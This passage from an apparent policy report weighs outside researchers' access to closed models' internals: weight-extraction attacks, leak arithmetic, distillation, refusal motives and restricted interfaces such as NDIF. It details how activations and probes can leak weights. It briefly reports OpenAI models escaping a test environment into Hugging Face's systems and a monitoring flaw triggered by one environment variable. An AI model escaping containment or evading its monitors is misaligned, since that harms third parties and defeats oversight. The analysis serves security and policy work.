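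Rounding the outputs or adding noise helped only against an attacker who didn't adapt. Curvature is a difference between outputs divided by the square of the step size, so doubling the step cuts the effect of a rounding error to a quarter. When Hasan and Vassilev chose better step sizes, the average similarity returned to about 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise.

In the most complete attack so far, published in December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered a whole layer, including attention, normalisation and the feed-forward step, using only its output at the last position (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*). They first estimated the combined effect of attention, then the feed-forward step, and finally separated the attention heads, the parallel parts of the attention step. They also sent each sequence twice, the second time with every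 number negated. This reverses the sign of what attention adds but leaves everything else about attention unchanged, which gives the attacker a second set of equations for the same unknowns.

The largest layer Zheng and colleagues attacked had about 1.05 million weights. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%, even when the original ran at the 16-bit precision common in real models. Earlier attacks on comparable combinations of components mostly relied on more precise arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues also describe a concurrent method for small models with several layers, but its experiments used very high-precision arithmetic, and it assumes the attacker sees the final vectors at every position.

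Neither result shows that an attacker could steal a frontier model through its chat window. Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send arbitrary vectors, but a customer can send only text. They used a synthetic layer without positional encodings, which mark each token's position. At the largest size, they needed 0.26 to 0.47 queries per weight. At the lower rate, extracting one layer of the example model would take more than 800 million queries.

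The results suggest that developers should be stricter about some kinds of write access than others. Activation patching with arbitrary vectors gives a researcher roughly the access these attacks assume. A researcher who can only steer along one approved direction controls just the strength of the change, so they can explore only a single line through a space with 16,384 dimensions. The probe study in the previous section needs only this kind of steering.

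### Comparing activations with weights by size

A rough check on any request is to compare how much data leaves the developer with the size of the model. The example model's 320 billion weights take up about 640 gigabytes at two bytes each.

| What leaves | Size | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One layer's activations, averaged over each of 3,000 answers | 98 megabytes | 0.015% |
| One layer's activations for a billion tokens | 33 terabytes | About 50 times |
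| All layers' activations for a billion tokens | 3.3 petabytes | About 5,000 times |

The first row contains 49 million numbers, too few to determine even one of the model's larger matrices, since a square matrix of that width has 268 million entries. A developer could approve thousands of studies of that size before releasing as many numbers as the model has weights.

Comparing sizes is less informative when the record is larger than the weights. Thirty-three terabytes from one layer contain many more numbers than the model has weights, but no matched inputs and outputs for any single matrix. A full record at every layer, however, very quickly becomes large enough to worry about, equaling the weights in size after about 200,000 tokens, the length of a long novel.

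### How RUSI and RAND rate the danger

Hurel and colleagues rate each type of access as a high, medium or low risk for several kinds of harm. "Capability reconstruction" in their scheme means learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one. These are some of their ratings:

| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
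| Queries and outputs, including logits | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Low | High |

They conclude that changing internals is the riskiest type of access overall, because somebody could tamper with the model. In research, the risk depends on which copy the researcher changes. A steering experiment changes the model for only one run, and fine-tuning a separate copy doesn't affect the model that customers use.

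The "high" rating that Hurel and colleagues give to theft by reading internals is a poor guide to the risk of most interpretability requests. They put activations, weights and architecture in one category, and the theft they have in mind is direct copying of the weights. A researcher who reads the averaged activations of one layer therefore gets the same rating as one who downloads the model. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and open to revision, and separating these two cases would be a good first revision.

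Developers already accept a risk whenever they sell access to a model. A competitor with only a customer account can train its own model on the answers it receives, a practice called distillation. Internal access adds to this risk.

Many of the safeguards that Hurel and colleagues recommend are standard computer security, such as hardware security keys, session logs, accounts that expire automatically, and environments from which users can't export files. They also suggest secure enclaves for work with model weights. They assign most technical measures to the developer but make screening, training and incident reporting joint responsibilities. Account expiry deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a hacker can use a forgotten login to collect data unnoticed for months.

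For the weights themselves, the usual reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, an American research organisation. They define five security levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- SL3: organised cybercriminals and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable states.
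- SL5: those states' highest-priority operations.

A university that received a copy of the weights would need to match the developer's security, since a thief would attack whichever site was weaker. Few academic departments could defend a server against organised criminals, let alone a state. Researchers who work through the developer's systems don't create a second site to defend, although their accounts and laptops still need protection.

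### A few researchers among many employees

Developers already trust their own staff with internal access, so the question is how much risk a few outsiders would add. Developers don't generally publish how many people can reach a model's weights, so this comparison uses an invented example.

Suppose 300 employees have access, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a leak, whether through dishonesty, carelessness or a hacked account. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%. Giving five outside researchers the same access for four months, each with twice the annual risk, would add 5 × 0.0002 × ⅓, or about 0.03 percentage points. This is a relative increase of roughly 1% in the developer's total risk.

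This is a good answer to the claim that outside access would greatly weaken a developer's security, but it doesn't show that the access is worthwhile. If a leak would cost the developer $10 billion, a 0.03-percentage-point increase in risk is an expected loss of over $3 million, which could easily exceed what the developer expects to gain from one academic study. The comparison also depends heavily on how many employees can reach the weights. If only ten people can, the same five researchers would raise the risk by about a third.

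The assumption that outsiders are only twice as risky might also be wrong. A developer can dismiss its employees and monitor their computers, but it has less control over a visiting academic. A state might find it easier to pressure a doctoral student than to break into a well-defended company. However, vetted researchers are few, their access ends on a known date, and a developer can log everything they do. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably reduce the risk further. They do warn that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, a risk that an employee with a single employer doesn't pose in the same way.

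The calculation also assumes that outsiders have the same access as employees, which hardly any study requires. If the researchers can only run approved experiments and take away 98 megabytes of results, they should be much less likely than an employee to steal the weights. The main remaining risk is that they find and reveal a way around the safeguards.

### Risks that build up and risks that come with a copy

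Extraction through an interface is gradual. A user can learn almost nothing from one logit vector, the model's width from a few thousand, and the output matrix from a larger collection. The developer can limit the total number of requests, or cut off access when their pattern looks suspicious. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem, since each query may look harmless while evidence of an attack accumulates over many.

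The developer has to count what researchers read across all projects, not just within each one. If one group reads the values entering a matrix and another reads the values leaving it on the same public texts, neither can reconstruct the matrix alone, but together they can. A single group that returns every year for a slightly different study could also gather enough. Carlini and colleagues raise a similar problem with limits on customers, who can open several accounts, and note that pooling everyone's query records to catch this creates its own privacy risks. Combined access is easier to track for ten approved research groups, whose identities and purposes the developer knows, than for millions of customers.

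A copy of the weights can expose the whole model at once. Anyone who has it can run the model without limits, remove its safety training and pass it on, and the developer can't revoke access by closing an account. Meta could not withdraw LLaMA once it was on BitTorrent. Query limits and rounding don't prevent this, so the developer has to control where the copy is kept and who can reach it.

A researcher can leak a short secret, such as a string that defeats the model's safety training, without copying the model or making many queries. A developer can't prevent this kind of leak by limiting how much data researchers export, but it can often repair the damage by changing the safeguards, provided the researcher reports the problem before publishing it.

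## Why developers have commercial reasons to refuse

A developer may refuse a request even when the risk to its weights is very low, as when a researcher asks for one layer's averaged activations, agrees to work on the developer's servers and takes away only a small probe. Goyal and colleagues write that companies resist auditors' requests to protect trade secrets and privacy. Lawsuits, costs and the value of the developer's own interpretability work can also be reasons to refuse. Developers rarely explain publicly why they refused a particular request, so most of the evidence about their motives comes from what they hide and what they have agreed to elsewhere.

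### What a competitor could learn

A competitor could benefit from knowing how a developer built a model, even without the weights. Activations reveal the model's width and, if a researcher sees every layer, its depth. Training data and earlier checkpoints are probably more useful, because they show what the developer trained the model on and what each stage of training changed. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that leading developers withheld training data partly for competitive reasons.

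Developers guard even small details, such as the two model widths that OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold.

People who work inside a company learn things beyond what they came to study. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, such as research plans, from tacit knowledge, such as how engineers make AI agents perform better. An evaluator may pick up either by overhearing a conversation, and export controls cannot remove it from their memory.

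The risk is greater when an evaluator serves several developers. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. In July and August METR worked at OpenAI's offices with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate a security incident. Someone who had seen one company's monitoring system could easily give the other better advice as a result, without meaning to pass anything on. OpenAI evidently considers this risk manageable, since it chose METR again for its November pilot.

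One safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which an evaluator may not join a competitor. OpenAI includes such periods in the pilot's rules, along with disclosure of conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues compare cooling-off periods with the one-year restriction that bars certain senior US bank examiners from paid work for institutions they have supervised. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be free to go straight to a rival. A doctoral student would find a cooling-off period harder to accept than an evaluation firm's employee, because the student may soon want a job at a rival developer.

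Secrecy rules can also deter the employees whose help an outsider needs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. These accounts don't settle who was right, but the firings give any employee a good reason to get written permission before helping an outsider.

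### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Richer outputs make distillation cheaper because the copying model, or "student", learns more from each query. In the earlier example, "Lima" had a logit of 12 and "Cusco" a logit of 9. If these were the only possible tokens, their probabilities would be about 95% and 5%. A competitor who saw only sampled answers would need about 475 of them (0.05 × 0.95/0.01²) to estimate the 5% with a standard error of one percentage point, but one query that returned log-probabilities would be enough to calculate it.

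Raw reasoning also helps someone copy a model because it shows the steps that lead to an answer. The reasoning for a mathematics problem can contain thousands of tokens, even when the answer is a single number.

OpenAI has acknowledged a commercial motive for showing users of its o1 models a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) lists "competitive advantage" among the reasons, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI argued that the reasoning is informative only if the model can reason freely, so the company could not train it to follow its policies and did not want to show users the unfiltered result. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) interpreted "competitive advantage" as a wish to stop other developers from training on the reasoning. As a software developer, he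 objected to paying for text he couldn't see.

Hiding reasoning has since become standard. Leading providers now do it to protect intellectual property and limit information leaks, according to a paper abstract quoted in Schneier's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026). OpenAI now puts more emphasis on safety. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) presents protecting exact reasoning as a matter of cyber safety and discusses distillation as a threat to national security.

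*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that student models trained on coding and defensive security tasks did better when they learned from the exact reasoning than from summaries. This supports both the commercial reason and the safety reason, since a student that is better at security work is a stronger product and more useful to an attacker.

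In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. One of the new safeguards discards a model's earlier reasoning if the user edits a message that came before it. This also prevents researchers from running a useful experiment: keeping the reasoning, changing the context and watching what the model does next. O'Shei objects that users lose an early warning that an agent has stopped following instructions.

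In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful research technique in itself, but say these companies made it the core of their strategy, which shortened development and cut costs.

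The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

At least one detail in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, among the models it copied. The error doesn't refute the broader accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details.

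The routes in the agencies' summary include ordinary programming interfaces, cloud providers, resellers, proxies and shared premium subscriptions, but no research programmes. A probe study of 5,000 transcripts with 1,000 tokens each would involve 5 million tokens, or 0.5% of one billion. This adds little to the risk of distillation, especially if the text stays with the developer.

A programme that let researchers export raw reasoning in bulk would be different, and it may become more attractive to distillers as other routes close. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

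The agencies also recommend that developers subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Researchers who send thousands of similar prompts may be mistaken for distillers and unknowingly publish results based on altered answers. They should ask the developer to exempt their account from such measures and to confirm this in writing.

### Findings that reach a court or the press

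An outside study may find that a model has memorised long passages of a copyrighted book, or that it treats two groups of people differently. A rights holder or an unhappy customer could then use the finding in a lawsuit. People may also misread findings about a model's internals. A probe might show that a model represents a loan applicant's race but doesn't use it, and a journalist or an opposing lawyer might wrongly assume that it does.

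Confidentiality does not always keep a finding out of court. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. The case shows that outside investigators' records can become evidence, but it gives little indication of how a court would treat a probe. Goyal and colleagues attribute the calls for independent oversight partly to a wave of lawsuits over chatbot-related harms. Those lawsuits also give developers a reason to avoid creating new evidence.

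Fear of bad findings can also influence which studies a developer approves. Harrington and Vermeulen describe developers as gatekeepers who can favour research that fits their priorities or is less commercially threatening. Outsiders rarely see rejected proposals, so this bias would be hard to detect from published work.

Developers and researchers can limit the risk by agreeing on a procedure in advance. The researcher can promise to tell the developer about any legal demand for records, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material. The developer can check a report for factual errors and publish a response. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. These clauses would remove most of the reputational risk, but readers would have little reason to trust a programme that published only the studies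 the developer liked. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, because any credible assessment might find something embarrassing.

### What a study costs the developer

Outside researchers need vetting, accounts, a contract and somebody to answer their questions. For on-site work, Charnock and colleagues add company-managed devices, supervised workspaces and escorts to this list. In their January paper, they warn that a developer may lack staff with experience of the necessary safeguards, or that its experienced staff may be busy. Longer studies can also interfere with a release.

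By a rough estimate, staff time costs more than computing. The example request for a lie-detection study needed an engineer for two hours a week over four months, or about 35 hours. If legal work, vetting and new software take another 200 hours, and staff time costs $300 an hour, the total is about $70,000. Running the earlier example model on a billion tokens, far more than this study needs, took about 450 chip-hours, which would cost $1,350 at $3 per chip-hour. These prices are assumptions, but computing would have to cost about fifty times as much to match the staff cost.

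Most of that staff time goes into setting up the first project. If later groups can use the same contract and software, ten groups would need about 550 hours in total (200 + 10 × 35), or 55 hours each instead of 235. A shared programme is therefore easier to justify than access for one laboratory, and a funder could pay for the setup. Money won't always be enough, because the engineer who knows how to save activations may also be the one the developer needs for its next release, and neither a university nor a funder can quickly hire a replacement.

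### Interpretability as an asset

A developer that understands its model better can improve it faster. Anthropic's researchers used activations to trace unwanted replies in Russian and Arabic to badly translated training examples, and fixing such faults benefits customers. If outsiders published a method for finding them, competitors could use it too.

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire shows how much this knowledge may be worth. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership. Goodfire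 reportedly turned down a sale (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). It later joined OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments, although OpenAI's rival Anthropic is one of its backers.

The reported price is good evidence that OpenAI values interpretability, but weak evidence that it would refuse academics access to protect its own work in the field. OpenAI would have been buying a company with staff and software, and a developer that wants to buy expertise could also welcome more of it from universities. Anthropic's behaviour is further evidence against this motive, since it has published its natural language autoencoder method and released trained versions for open models. Developers seem readier to share methods than access to their own models. Anthropic's release lets other people improve the method without learning anything confidential about Claude.

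### What a developer gains

Outside researchers do work that the developer would otherwise have to pay for, and they may notice things its own staff overlook. During a three-week visit to Anthropic, METR found previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single environment variable (a setting that software reads when it runs) made the monitoring system misclassify the activity of internal AI agents, so it was much less likely to check them. The visit concerned monitoring, not activations, but it shows that one outsider can find a serious fault quickly.

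Finding faults early can save a lot of money. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" as a result.

In the previous section's invented example, the expected loss from giving five outsiders deep access was a little over $3 million. If an incident would cost the developer $500 million, access would have to reduce its probability by about 0.7 percentage points to cover that loss. A study of a current safety problem could plausibly achieve that, but a study of how models represent grammar almost certainly could not, so other benefits would have to justify it.

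Granting access also brings a developer credibility. Altman said in November 2026 that outside opinions on safety would be "increasingly important and valuable", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But researchers told NPR that the new programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. A developer that announces generous access and then offers less may draw more criticism than if it had promised little.

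Access can also help developers recruit. A doctoral student who has spent four months with a developer's model and tools is easier to assess and train than a stranger. Recruitment is a better reason to grant access for research than for audits, because an auditor who hopes for a job has a reason to be lenient. Charnock and colleagues note that US law bars senior audit staff from taking senior financial posts at a client within a year of auditing it.

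### Why no developer wants to go first

Much of the benefit of general research goes to everyone, while the developer that opens its model bears the costs. Suppose each of five developers could host a study that costs it $10 million in staff time, risk and bad publicity, and that each study produces a method worth $4 million to every developer. If only one developer hosts a study, it loses $6 million and each rival gains $4 million. If all five host studies, each gains 5 × $4 million − $10 million, or $10 million. But a developer that refuses while the other four host studies gains $16 million. Each developer therefore does best by refusing, whatever the others do, and when all five refuse, none of them gains anything.

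Bad publicity gives developers a further reason to refuse. If only one developer allows an outside study, the press can report the faults found in its model while those in competitors' models stay hidden. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments can expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risks while shielding developers that don't take part.

This problem affects audits less than academic research, because a fault in a developer's own model is mainly that developer's to fix. This may help explain why METR and Apollo Research have worked inside frontier developers while no university group is known to have had access to a closed frontier model's activations. An academic studying a general question can improve the odds of access by adding something directly useful to the host, such as a test of its existing monitors. Giving the host an early look at the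 results also raises its share of the benefit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI already asks outside safety assessors for time to fix the problems they find before they publish.

Developers can also commit together. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators and Altman then made a similar promise, so one company's promise may have put pressure on the other. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies also came close to a reciprocal arrangement. Stress tests need not involve access to model internals, but if competitors can consider testing each other's models, commercial secrecy does not rule out all outside scrutiny.

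### Telling a security reason from a commercial one

A developer can have both commercial and security reasons for the same refusal. Hiding raw reasoning protects OpenAI's product, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that it also withholds something useful to attackers. Anthropic loses money to distillers, but it also argues that they copy capabilities without building equally strong safeguards, which is a real safety concern. It would be unfair to dismiss these statements because the companies benefit from them, but researchers still have good reason to ask a developer that cites "security" what it thinks could go wrong. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers share their specific reasons when they deny an evaluator's request, and a researcher can reasonably ask for the same.

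Comparing a refused request with the access commercial partners already have can help show whether the refusal is commercial. OpenAI has agreed to let Goodfire analyse model internals in the pilot, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether OpenAI is paying, so Goodfire is only an approximate example of a paid partnership. Still, the arrangement shows that OpenAI accepts some outside access to internals. A university that offered to work under the same conditions could ask why its request is more dangerous. The answer might be that its vetting is weaker, which is a security reason, or that Goodfire's work is more useful to OpenAI, which is a commercial one.

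Another check is to offer a channel that removes the stated risk and see whether the answer changes.

| Stated risk | What the researcher could offer | What might still justify a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could use activations to rebuild the model | Activations stay on the developer's servers, and only a probe and its scores leave | Flaws in the new software, or staff time |
| A rival could train on the raw reasoning | Researchers read it on site and export only their labels | The cost of supervision |
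| Researchers could take knowledge to a competitor | A cooling-off period and disclosure of conflicts | Knowledge that stays valuable after the period ends |
| A thief could misuse the model | Study of an older model that open-weight models have overtaken | Design details that newer models share |

If the developer refuses the new channel too, it has to give another reason. It may still be sincere, since the new channel may have risks of its own. In the last row, a thief would gain little from stealing a model weaker than one that anyone can download, so if the developer still refuses, it is likely trying to protect a confidential design, avoid possible embarrassment or save money.

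A commercial reason for refusing can be legitimate, and knowing it helps the researcher make a better offer. A funder's money or a later start date might persuade a developer that is short of engineers, but stronger encryption won't. If the developer is worried about revealing confidential design details, the researcher could agree to describe a layer as "two-thirds of the way through the model" instead of giving its number.

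## Running researchers' experiments through a restricted interface

Remote execution lets a researcher work with a model's activations while they stay on the developer's servers. The researcher sends an experiment to the machine that runs the model and gets back only the results. Researchers already study open-weight models this way through NNsight, a programming library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service. No frontier developer is publicly known to offer outsiders an equivalent for a closed model.

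### How an experiment runs on someone else's machine

In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and wants to know what happens if three neurons in one layer are strongly active.

1. The researcher writes a few lines of code that name the layer, the three neurons and their new value, 10.
2. NNsight records these instructions as an "intervention graph", a description of the operations and the places where they attach to the model. "Getters" copy values from the model into the experiment, and "setters" put values back.
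3. The researcher's computer sends the graph and the prompt to NDIF.
4. The server runs the model as far as the chosen layer, makes the change and then runs the remaining layers.
5. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked with the command `.save()`, which here are the model's outputs.

The change inverts the meaning of the answer, so the model produces "lie" where it would have produced "truth".

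The same procedure works for computing gradients, patching activations and training probes. In a patching study, the server can calculate the difference between two logits and return one number per prompt. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, which sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back. NDIF was much faster for patching and about equally fast without edits. Communicating with NDIF added a roughly constant delay regardless of model size. For models with 3 billion or more parameters, that delay was shorter than the time needed to load the model onto the researcher's own allocated hardware.

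Anthropic had a similar internal system, Garçon, by 2021. It ran any code a researcher submitted, so users could not safely share a running model and each needed their own. NNsight's graphs contain only recognised operations, so many users can share one model. Developers may already have much of the necessary software, but they would have to restrict it before letting outsiders use it.

### NDIF in 2026

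The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF with a $9 million grant, according to Northeastern University, which leads the project. The service is free. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as loaded, with the 405-billion version and DeepSeek R1 (671 billion) on standby. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, researchers can also load other open models on demand, including training checkpoints.

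All this runs at the University of Illinois on one machine with eight H200 chips and six machines with four older A40 chips each. The eight H200s together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the 640-gigabyte example model from earlier sections would fit on that one machine. A developer therefore wouldn't need a large cluster to run a small research service.

NDIF reports use by more than 100 universities and laboratories, and says that over 110 published papers used the service or the NNsight library. Some of those papers may have used only NNsight, which also runs on a researcher's own computer. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, researchers who want to use the service need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, and must create an account through CILogin, an identity service.

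### What a closed model would add

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt NDIF's design for closed models and still keep their weights secret. Adapting it would take some work, because NDIF mainly protects users from each other, and a developer also needs to protect the model from its users.

NDIF gives users a copy of the parameters so that nobody can alter the model for everyone else. This is sensible for an open model, but it doesn't keep a closed model's weights secret, because the copy contains the same numbers. Blocking direct reads of the weights isn't enough either, because a user who can set a matrix's input to (1, 0, 0, …) and save the output learns the matrix's first column.

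NNsight also starts by downloading a skeleton of the model, which contains no weights but describes its layers, and developers keep such details secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving which model produced an answer, lists width, depth, number formats and hidden prompts among the details a provider must protect, and gives outsiders only upper bounds on size. To protect width and depth, a closed version of NNsight could offer named reading points, such as "late layer", and remove vector sizes from its error messages.

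NDIF's director proposes a further protection in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024). The service would cap outgoing data so tightly that stealing a very large model would take all users' combined bandwidth for many months or years, and a vigilant host would notice the theft. With a cap of one gigabyte a day, extracting the example model's weights would take 640 days. The cap is practical because researchers can do most of their calculations on the server and download very little.

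A cap protects smaller secrets less well. Users could extract the example model's 3.2-gigabyte output matrix in four days. If they could train a small imitation of the model on the server, they could extract an 8-billion-parameter copy in only 16 days. Bau also suggests neutral hosts that don't compete with developers. But a developer would have to hand over its weights and trust a second site to defend them, so it would probably prefer to run the service itself.

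### What each restriction costs

| Restriction | Leak it closes | Research it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only between layers, at a few approved points | Solving for a matrix from its inputs and outputs | Circuit tracing, and searches for the most informative layer |
| Writing only along approved directions | Attacks that feed chosen vectors into a layer | Activation patching, and steering along new directions |
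| Returning derived results instead of activations | Bulk export of activations | Unplanned analysis, and inspection of odd cases by eye |
| Budgets for queries and output | Extraction that builds up over time | Training sparse autoencoders, and many repeated runs |
| Logging every request | None directly, but it exposes suspicious patterns across projects | Tests that an auditor needs to keep secret from the developer |
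| A fixed list of permitted operations, with review of submitted code | Programs that attack the server or copy its files | Methods that need unsupported operations |
| Identity checks | Stolen logins, and one person with several accounts | Work by people who can't meet the conditions, such as NDIF's US link |

Logging is a bigger risk for audits than for research. A developer that sees an auditor's test prompts could train the next version of its model on them. An academic has less to lose, although a log would show the developer's interpretability team their unfinished ideas.

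The restriction on writing could be looser than the table suggests. Activation patching needs only vectors that the model itself produced, whereas the strongest extraction attacks insert vectors of the attacker's choice. An intervention graph records where each value came from, so the server could accept only vectors copied unchanged from another run. They would have to be unchanged because a user who could scale and add enough of them could build any vector.

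Derived results can also reveal more than they appear to. Suppose an interface returns activations only as averages over at least 100 answers. A researcher requests the average for answers 1 to 100, then the average for answers 1 to 101. Multiplying the second by 101 and subtracting 100 times the first gives the activations for answer 101, apart from rounding error. The server therefore has to check how much requests overlap as well as how many answers each one covers.

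### Training a lie detector without seeing the activations

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 transcripts labelled honest or dishonest and wants to train a probe on a closed model of width 16,384. With open models, researchers commonly download the activations and do the rest locally, a workflow described in the documentation for lmprobe, a package for training probes. The restricted interface doesn't let the researcher download the activations, so that workflow isn't possible here.

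The researcher first tests the code on an open model, then uploads the transcripts and labels. The server runs the model on each transcript, reads one late layer at every token of the answer and averages the results into one vector per transcript. At two bytes per number, the 10,000 vectors take up about 330 megabytes. If the transcripts average 1,000 tokens, this stage needs about 4.5 chip-hours.

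The server then trains the probe σ(w · h + b) on 8,000 of the vectors and tests it on the other 2,000. It should also train a control on shuffled labels. If the control predicted the shuffled labels of the test transcripts, that would indicate a fault in the code. The researcher downloads the probe (about 33 kilobytes) and the 2,000 test scores (about 4 kilobytes), which together are about one nine-thousandth the size of the activations.

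The probe still contains some information about those activations, because training builds w by adding and subtracting them. Suppose two transcripts have the activation vectors (4, 2) and (1, 3), and the server takes one training step from w = 0 with a learning rate of 1. The step adds half of each vector labelled a lie and subtracts half of each vector labelled honest. If only the first transcript is labelled a lie, w becomes (1.5, −0.5). If both are, w becomes (2.5, 2.5). A researcher who requests both probes can add them to get (4, 2), the first transcript's activations.

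This leak is easy to limit. Each probe has only as many weights as one activation vector has entries, so recovering all 10,000 vectors would take about 10,000 probes. A developer that allowed 20 probes per project, each trained on at least 1,000 transcripts, would reveal very little. It could also keep the probe on the server and return only scores, which would hide the model's width. But other researchers would then need access to the server to use the probe.

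The researcher's bigger problem is finding mistakes. If the code accidentally averages activations over the instructions as well as the answer, the probe may detect an instruction to lie and get an excellent score for the wrong reason. Someone with the activations could check this immediately. Requesting the probe's score at every token in a few transcripts is a good substitute. A 300-token answer produces 600 bytes of scores, which would show whether the probe responds to the lie or to something else.

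### Fine-tuning and steering endpoints

A developer can offer fine-tuning, a narrower service that doesn't run researchers' experiments. The researcher uploads examples, the developer trains a separate copy of the model on them, and the researcher queries that copy. No activations leave the developer's systems. The main risk is that someone will use the service to remove the model's safety training, so developers have reason to screen the examples. Strict screening would also block auditors who train on harmful examples to find hidden abilities, so they would need an exemption.

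Bucknall and Trager want fine-tuning services to disclose more about the training algorithm. Without those details, a researcher who fails to bring out an ability can't tell whether the model lacks it or the service changed too few weights. Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service for open-weight models, shows that users can have a lot of control over training without running their own code on the machine that holds the weights.

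A steering endpoint accepts a prompt and a strength, steers the model by that amount along a fixed direction, and returns its answer. Apollo Research calls these "steerable endpoints" and wants evaluators to have them. The researcher doesn't need to see the direction, so the endpoint reveals little about the weights.

However, an endpoint with only one direction would be poorly suited to research. Outside researchers would need the control that Anthropic's staff used in Mythos Preview, so the endpoint should also include several random directions of equal length. The developer could generate these without revealing anything new.

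Anthropic tried something similar in 2024, when it invited developers to apply for a Beta Steering API that let them strengthen or weaken a subset of Claude's internal features. Anthropic warned on the sign-up form that not everyone would get in. It could monitor what testers did and revoke their access at any time for any reason, and testers were not allowed to use steering to bypass Claude's ethical training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* reports that Anthropic was still researching the technology and did not intend it for production use. The form did not offer a way to read activations.

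*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024), from Anthropic, shows what a user of a restricted interface would control. It lists feature 24442848, labeled "gender bias awareness". Durmus et al. asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". With the steering factor at 0, its suggestions included both "she answered kindly" and "he took the time to explain thoroughly". A user could test whether the label is accurate by raising or lowering the factor and seeing how the completions changed, but could not look for features that Anthropic had left out of the interface.

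Anthropic could change or discontinue the Beta Steering API without notice, so it would have been a weak basis for a long study. It is still a useful precedent, because a frontier developer was willing to let selected outsiders change a closed model's internal features through an interface. No frontier developer appears to have announced a successor.

### Layers of protection

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend several layers of safeguards for remote evaluations. They rank threats by the attacker's resources and by how much deliberate intent each threat requires. An access key posted online by accident needs neither, while espionage by a state needs a great deal of both. Their safeguards have five aims:

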